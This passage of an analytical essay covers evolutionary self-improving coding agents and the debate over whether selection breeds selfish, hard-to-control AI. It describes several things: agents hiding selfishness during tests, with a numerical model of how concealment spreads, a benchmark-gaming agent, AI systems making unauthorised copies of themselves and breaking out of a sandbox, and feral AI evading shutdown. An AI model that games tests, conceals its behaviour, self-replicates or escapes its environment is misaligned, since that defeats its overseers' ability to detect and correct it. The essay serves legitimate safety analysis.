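CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E averages over the ways the rest of the search might go. They proved that a program with exact knowledge of CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine, under simplifying assumptions such as repeatable tests and a value that depends only on the final agent. In practice nobody knows CMP in advance, so HGM estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

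estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose that two sibling agents, B and C, have two children each, and that every agent has taken 20 tests:

| Agent | Tests passed | Own score | Score of the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 60% | 24/60 = 40% |
| B's children | 7 and 5 | 35% and 25% | 35% and 25% |
| C | 8 | 40% | 30/60 = 50% |
| C's children | 11 and 11 | 55% each | 55% each |

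B is the best programmer of the six, but its children are much worse, while both of C's children are better than C. The DGM's formula gives B a weight of 0.24 and C a weight of 0.09, so the program would choose B nearly three times as often as C. HGM instead ranks C above B. Both methods would probably choose C's children most often, since they have good scores and no children of their own yet, but HGM would waste fewer attempts on B.

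HGM draws a random value for each agent from the range that its test results make plausible, then expands the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen even when another agent has a higher estimate. HGM also decides separately when to create agents and when to test them, so a child that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a full set of tests.

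The pooled figure predicted descendants' success much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, even after the team excluded the results most closely tied to the outcome. The performance gains are less clear. With the same first agent, the same language models and 800 tests each, HGM scored 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, though HGM used less than half as much processor time. In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%.

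Scoring an agent by its descendants is closer to biological fitness than scoring it by its own test results. But biological fitness counts offspring, whereas HGM measures how well they do on a test that people chose. An agent with a hundred descendants that did poorly on the test would have a low HGM score but very high biological fitness. Cattle breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders judge a bull by how much milk its daughters give.

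*Beyond the Node* (2026) adapts the idea to a search for problem-solving rules and gives distant descendants less weight, on the grounds that later changes weaken an ancestor's influence. It weights a result k generations away by λ^k, where the decay factor λ is below 1.

### Rewriting the improver

Coding agents are a special case, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that evolved to write poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that plans and makes changes into one program, and let agents edit both:

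| Part of the system | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and workflow for the task | Agents can change them | Agents can change them |
| Procedure that decides what to improve | Fixed | Agents can change it |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed, except in preliminary trials |
| Benchmarks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |

One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers. The hyperagents' median test score rose from 0 to 0.71, though it started at 0 partly because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The original DGM's median stayed at 0. A version of the DGM that the researchers had adapted by hand reached 0.59, and the difference between its score and the hyperagents' was not statistically significant.

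A transfer test gives better evidence that the improver had improved. The researchers took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics, froze the part that makes changes, and gave it 50 attempts to produce agents that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver made no progress in the typical run, while the evolved ones made substantial progress. Nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than the accompanying task-solving code. The hyperagents had added, among other things, a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

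Such tests are uncommon. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, and found that only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points on equal budgets. One of the four, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), took two copies of the same system and applied the original improver to one and a rewritten improver to the other. The original added 4.9 points on average, and the rewritten one added 7.2.

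Progress is not always steady. In *RSIFlow* (2026), five successive improvers each worked on the same starting agent, which scored 48 on coding. The first two produced scores of 48 and 46, and the last three produced scores between 67 and 69. Scores for using software tools barely changed under any of them.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which replays records of past discoveries to improve its exploration policy but does not change the coding agent itself.

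Like Promptbreeder's mutation prompts, an improver in these systems spreads when what it produces succeeds. This selects for the ability to evolve, although people still define what counts as success.

### How to classify self-rewriting agents

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem, where selection arises without that human control. They regard some current methods, including the DGM, as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, quotes a passage in which they stress that the DGM's open-ended exploration improves its ability to code as well as its benchmark results. They also worry about speed. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random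 mutations. The DGM already does something like this, because each edit responds to one of the parent's failures.

Boudry answers that people chose both benchmarks, that scores on them largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces on its own. He likens the DGM to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, a comparison he credits to the chatbot Claude.

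Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong as well, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding what produced them. The DGM agent that got a perfect score supports the worry about testing. It doesn't make the DGM an ecosystem, because the agent was still selected by a score that people had defined.

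Boudry is right about the DGM as it stands. The search is also less open-ended than its description suggests, because it measures novelty only by counting an agent's children. But "edging closer" is a claim about direction, and the newer systems do let agents change more of the process. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds for such cases. For the DGM, the obvious measure is how much an agent's number of children depends on anything other than the benchmark.

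Two changes could break that dependence. One is to let agents edit the rule for choosing parents, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest as future work. If an edit applied to the whole archive, an agent that made its own lineage more likely to be chosen would gain descendants without solving more tasks. Fitness would then be emergent, even inside a sealed test environment. But if researchers tested each new rule separately and kept the one that led to the best coding agents, they would still be breeding, now by selecting among the rules.

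The other is to let agents launch their own copies and find the computing power to run them. As in Tierra, selection could then favour agents that take resources, whether or not this helps with any task. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution.

Retraining the language model inside the loop would let selection act on far more, including the model's own dispositions. But people would still set the fitness measure as long as benchmark scores determined which agents became parents, so retraining would not settle the matter either way.

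## Breeding or natural selection: the argument over what these methods produce

The disagreement over the Darwin Gödel Machine is part of a larger one about AI development. Some expect competition among AI systems to make them selfish, as competition among animals often did. Others reply that people are breeding AI much as they bred dogs, and that breeders can select for obedience. Population methods are useful for testing both views because it is usually clear what they copy and why.

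### Hendrycks: competition will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that lead to altruism in nature will mostly be missing between AI systems and people.

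He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions. He argues that there will be many different AI systems, and that new ones will resemble old ones because developers adapt earlier versions or at least reuse their designs and training data. He also expects customers to adopt some systems more widely than others. He requires only that successive versions resemble each other, not that they reproduce. This standard is looser than Godfrey-Smith's, and it also covers car designs and musical genres, which Hendrycks lists among his examples.

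A thought experiment supports the second premise. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is easy to switch off is less likely to be running next year than one a company can't do without. Altruism among animals often depends on kinship or returned favours, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people, and people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves.

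Hendrycks says an agent behaves selfishly if it spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over somebody's job usually counts, even if it has no concept of a person. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since useful software could be selfish in this sense without seeking anything.

Hendrycks also grants that selfishness need not involve seeking power. An agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring than by hoarding them. The argument that selection produces an acquisitive drive therefore also depends on assuming that gathering resources or influence leads to more copies. Hendrycks thinks it often will, because an agent with more influence can do its job better and so be adopted more widely. In the population experiments, too, hoarding could spread only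 where it improved an agent's chances of being copied.

### Boudry and Friederich: two meanings of selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In his first premise it means any process that meets the conditions, including deliberate breeding, but the evidence for his second premise comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners.

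Dogs met all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet they became less aggressive. Many breeds descend from animals that people chose for meekness and obedience, and owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding. On this view, domestication differs from blind selection in who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, and an animal population that escapes human control and breeds by itself has gone feral.

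By this test, population-based training is breeding, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people wrote the rules for choosing which networks the program copies.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that developers have less choice than they seem to because they must select whatever keeps them competitive. On that view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Some philosophers, including Robert Brandon, whom *The causes of COVID-19* quotes, also class artificial selection as a kind of natural selection. But the choice of term doesn't settle which traits will spread, and Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions can't either.

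Domestication alone is not very reassuring, however, because breeders get what they select for, and people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could breed AI systems for lethality, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Selfish traits can therefore still arise when humans set the fitness measure, depending on what the measure is and how the program uses it.

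Breeders can also get traits they never meant to select for. A breeder who overlooked the spite effect, for instance, could fully control reproduction and still produce agents that harm their rivals.

### Drexler: selection on parts

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether selection in AI acts on the same kind of thing as natural selection. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), he notes that an animal's line ends unless it survives long enough to reproduce, and that all of animals' mental capacities evolved because they helped with this. In machine learning, he argues, "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", which are judged by how well they perform a task.

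An AI system doesn't have to sustain itself. Engineers can store, copy or start it when they need it, and many applications combine several models for one brief task. Drexler therefore expects AI to have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. He also contrasts gradient descent, where even a poor intermediate version shows which way to improve, with evolution, where failed organisms contribute only by being eliminated.

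How well this fits depends on the method:

| Method | What selection does | Does Drexler's description fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Merges all the variants into one update, so bad ones also contribute | Yes |
| The final AlphaStar league | Sets which opponents an agent meets; main agents keep learning whether they win or lose | Mostly |
| Population-based training | Overwrites whole networks with altered copies of better ones | No |
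| Simple genetic algorithm | Copies the best whole networks and discards the rest | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Copies whole agent programs, but leaves the language model unchanged | Partly |

In population-based training, a network in the bottom fifth loses everything it has learned, much as a failed organism does, so Drexler's claim is too general. His conclusion is better supported, because a network in such a population can usually avoid replacement only by scoring well, and a wish to survive would give it no advantage.

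The hidden-incentive experiments are the exception, because agents in them could raise their own later scores. For copying whole agents to favour this kind of self-interest, the agents must also be able to affect whether the program copies them.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts that AI systems can come to pursue goals or preserve themselves. In a footnote, he lists possible causes, including reinforcement learning, imitation of people, and profit-seeking by companies or AI-run businesses. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on design choices that people could change.

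He plays down reinforcement learning because designers set the goal from outside, and because a system trained to win a game is not trained to want to play it. The Capture the Flag agents are a partial counterexample to the first point, because selection adjusted their internal rewards. They fit the second point well, since the program scheduled the matches and an agent gained nothing by wanting more of them.

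Language models learn from text by people who value their own survival and often pursue power, and they can imitate those patterns when the context calls for them. Drexler thinks that such behaviour is easier to change than an evolved drive. One result from Masumori and Ikegami supports him, since adding a single sentence eliminated most of GPT-4o's attacks on its neighbours. But imitation could also supply the variation that selection needs. If the copies of a model that were more inclined to gather resources also scored better, a population method would spread that inclination even though it hadn't created it.

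Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. His opponents need to show that all sufficiently capable AI will become dangerous, while he needs only one workable design that stays under control. This is a good answer to the universal claim, but not to Hendrycks, who expects some developers to build safe systems and others to outcompete them with less safe ones.

### Breeding for intelligence

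In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their subject is "evolvable AI", which, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, means systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral. They are much less reassured by breeding than Boudry and Friederich, though, and their argument has three steps:

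1. People can control how animals reproduce partly because people are more intelligent.
2. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which left that advantage intact, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability.
3. The better this breeding works, the weaker the breeders' control becomes.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* includes a figure from the paper that contrasts selection on traits linked to controllability with selection on traits that are not. The contrast is too sharp. Tameness is linked to control, and the release itself acknowledges that breeding has made domestic animals more controllable. AI developers can likewise select for both ability and obedience, but it is uncertain whether obedience can keep up with ability.

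Lande's equation, which describes how selection moves several traits at once, makes the disagreement more precise. Let s_c and s_k be the strengths of selection on capability and controllability. The change in controllability is then

Δk = G_ck · s_c + G_kk · s_k

G_kk measures how much controllability varies in the population, and G_ck measures how far the two traits vary together. If more capable systems tend to be harder to control, G_ck is negative. Suppose G_ck is −0.3, each trait has a variance of 1, and s_c is 1. If developers ignore controllability, it falls by 0.3 per round. They can hold it steady by selecting for it with a strength of 0.3, but capability then rises by 0.91 per round instead of 1.

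With these invented numbers, safety reduces progress by 9%. A stronger link would reduce it more, and a developer in a close race might not accept the loss. Neither side estimates how strong the link is, though Müller and colleagues wrote in their July reply to Boudry that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. The equation also leaves out sudden changes, such as a system becoming able to defeat the controls.

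### Are chess engines a fair comparison?

Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every human, yet they are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from explicit programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that skill at any task brings ambition with it, but it is weaker against the argument about control. A chess engine has no information about its operators and can only choose moves, so its skill has almost no effect on how easy it is to control. A general agent needs to write code, use other people's computers and predict what people will do, and the same skills would help it get around restrictions.

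In one of the reports of self-copying that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems used such skills to exploit weaknesses in host computers and make unauthorised copies of themselves. A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay pointed to another incident, in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These cases concern what systems can do and don't show that selection gave any system an inclination to escape.

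Dogs are a misleading comparison because breeders changed their temperament without making them as capable as people. Chess engines are misleading too, because they surpass people at chess, which has no bearing on control.

### Do imperfect tests select for passing tests?

Breeders can only remove the bad behaviour they detect. Hendrycks compares AI testing to US car emissions tests, which Volkswagen passed by installing software that changed how the engine ran during a test. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that thousands of generations of punishment failed to eliminate aggressive people because many of them behaved well when they might be caught.

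A small model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a population has 900 honest agents, 50 openly selfish ones and 50 that hide their selfishness during tests. Each round of testing removes 90% of the openly selfish agents and 10% of the concealed ones, and the survivors are otherwise copied equally:

| | Selfish share of the population | Concealed share of the selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
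| Before testing | 10% | 50% |
| After one round | 5.3% | 90% |
| After two rounds | 4.4% | 98.8% |

Testing makes the population safer overall while making the remaining selfishness harder to find. Concealed agents become more common relative to honest ones only if they have some other advantage. If a test catches a fraction d of them, and the rest leave 1 + b copies for every copy that an honest agent leaves, they spread when

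(1 − d)(1 + b) > 1

If the test catches 10% of concealed agents each round (d), the survivors must leave more than about 11% more copies than honest agents (b) for concealment to spread. If they leave 15% more, concealed agents double relative to honest ones about every 20 rounds. If the test caught half of them, the survivors would need to leave more than twice as many copies as honest agents. A weak test is therefore most dangerous when cheating also helps agents leave more copies, as it might if the score rewarded results that were easier to reach dishonestly.

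Boudry and Friederich object that an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. They are right that testing can't create the first selfish agent. But the first one could come from imitation or an accident of training, and the test would then affect which kind of agent survived. Concealment also doesn't require a plan, as Ofria's digital organisms showed.

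They also think a Darwinian account would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it. This objection is stronger, because developers change the training and the tests as well as discarding systems that fail. The model above leaves out these changes, and frequent improvements to a test could keep d high enough to prevent concealed agents from spreading.

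In July, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral* as part of an exchange on similar questions. It condenses the essay with the chess comparison. He considers it premature to call language models deceptive, because they are continuing the kind of story that the prompt sets up. In his second essay he adds that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

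That is roughly true of a single conversation with a finished model. It is not true during training if fooling the grader earns a higher score, because the score determines how the program changes the model or, in a population, which models it copies. Boudry also argues that deception lowers fitness because laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive, but this applies only to deception that is detected, as in the model described above.

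Rare failures are even harder to select against, a worry Müller and colleagues raise about judging systems by their behaviour. If trials are independent, developers need about 3/p of them without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. For a rate of one in a million, that means about three million trials. Even this assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Boudry's comparison with dog breeders is only partly reassuring, because he and Friederich admit that breeding without understanding sometimes went badly, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties.

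### Many breeders

Animal breeding usually had no central authority, and much of AI development has none either. Developers release some models with open weights, which anyone can download, alter and pass on. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for engagement, or a criminal for offensive ability.

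Boudry replies that selection by thousands of people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan. He argues that varied preferences should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type, just as dogs diverged into many breeds. If a criminal breeds a harmful AI, he says, the harm comes from the criminal's purposes, much as the harm of an addictive cigarette comes from the tobacco company's purposes.

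Having many breeders cancels out only the preferences on which they differ, so the ones they share still shape the result. Dogs vary widely in size and coat, but most breeds are tame because most breeders wanted tame dogs. If nearly all AI users want obedience, their combined choices will select for it. If nearly all of them keep systems that are awkward to replace, they will select for that too, without anyone having chosen it. *The sterile society* describes a similar tendency in human affairs, where intense selection on a proxy for success narrows the range of strategies that competitors use.

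Boudry's point about criminals settles who is to blame, but it leaves Müller, Steels and Szathmáry with most of what they need in practice, because someone who downloads a model can undo the original breeder's work. This doesn't mean that selection has become blind, and an altered model still reproduces only when people copy it.

### Markets as another layer of selection

Companies select among models before releasing them, and customers then select among the companies' products. Hendrycks treats this as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that products vary, descend from earlier products and succeed to different degrees, but they deny that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became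 safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition would lower its standards.

These examples show that a market can reward safety under favourable conditions. Plane crashes are visible, and the passengers choosing an airline are among those at risk. Electricity customers usually can't choose a safer reactor, so regulation probably deserves most of the credit for nuclear safety. Harm from AI may be hard to trace, or may fall on people who never bought the product. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that reactors have a few well-understood ways of failing, whereas general-purpose AI could fail in a great many ways.

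Hendrycks points to a trend in the other direction, from programs like Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because neural networks worked better. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition now encourages better alignment, since newer models score higher on alignment tests. Both trends could be real, because customers and developers can select against misbehaviour they see even as systems become harder to inspect.

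The market forms a second layer of selection above training, though its heredity is loose. A company whose model sells badly can copy a rival's ideas, so its next model may inherit little from the one that failed. Buyers choose each purchase deliberately, but no single person sets the fitness measure or plans which models survive, so market fitness falls somewhere between human-set and emergent.

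Market selection is also slow compared with training. If customers chose one of eight competing models, and all the next generation descended from it, the choice would supply log₂ 8 = 3 bits, by the same measure that gave roughly 0.4 bits for a round of population-based training. In both cases, a few rounds of selection could spread a disposition that training had already produced, but could hardly build a complicated one.

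Hendrycks and Drexler largely agree about what a market is likely to favour. Hendrycks expects systems that appear useful and are hard to remove. Drexler worries most about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that weaken human judgement and independence, and he gives social media algorithms as an early example. Such a system could acquire a great deal of influence because people kept giving it more, even if it had no drive for influence. This would still be acquisitive behaviour in the broad sense.

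### Going feral

All the parties agree that AI systems would be much more dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich describe systems that copy themselves and compete for computing time and money. If the copies also varied, selection could favour those that resisted being switched off. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that attempts to stamp such systems out would favour the ones best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the Hungarian release, AI and humanity rely on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need.

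Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down feral systems. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs differ from wolves because they keep many of the traits people bred into them. A feral AI might likewise start out docile, although selection would no longer keep it that way.

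Free borrowing between lineages may weaken natural selection, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it can also speed up adaptation. Borrowing genes, for example, helps bacteria become resistant sooner. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports the suggestion that an evolving AI could similarly work out which abilities it lacked and find code to supply them.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that highly intelligent AI would plan its own development and so escape blind selection. A single system with no rivals might escape it, but if many systems competed, each could plan carefully and selection would still act on the results, just as it acts on companies whose managers plan.

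The remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon this could happen and how much caution it justifies. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks. This assessment would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

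Both sides of the PNAS exchange nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The Hungarian release goes further and recommends "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Taken literally, that would also restrict open-weight models, which people copy freely even though they do not copy themselves.
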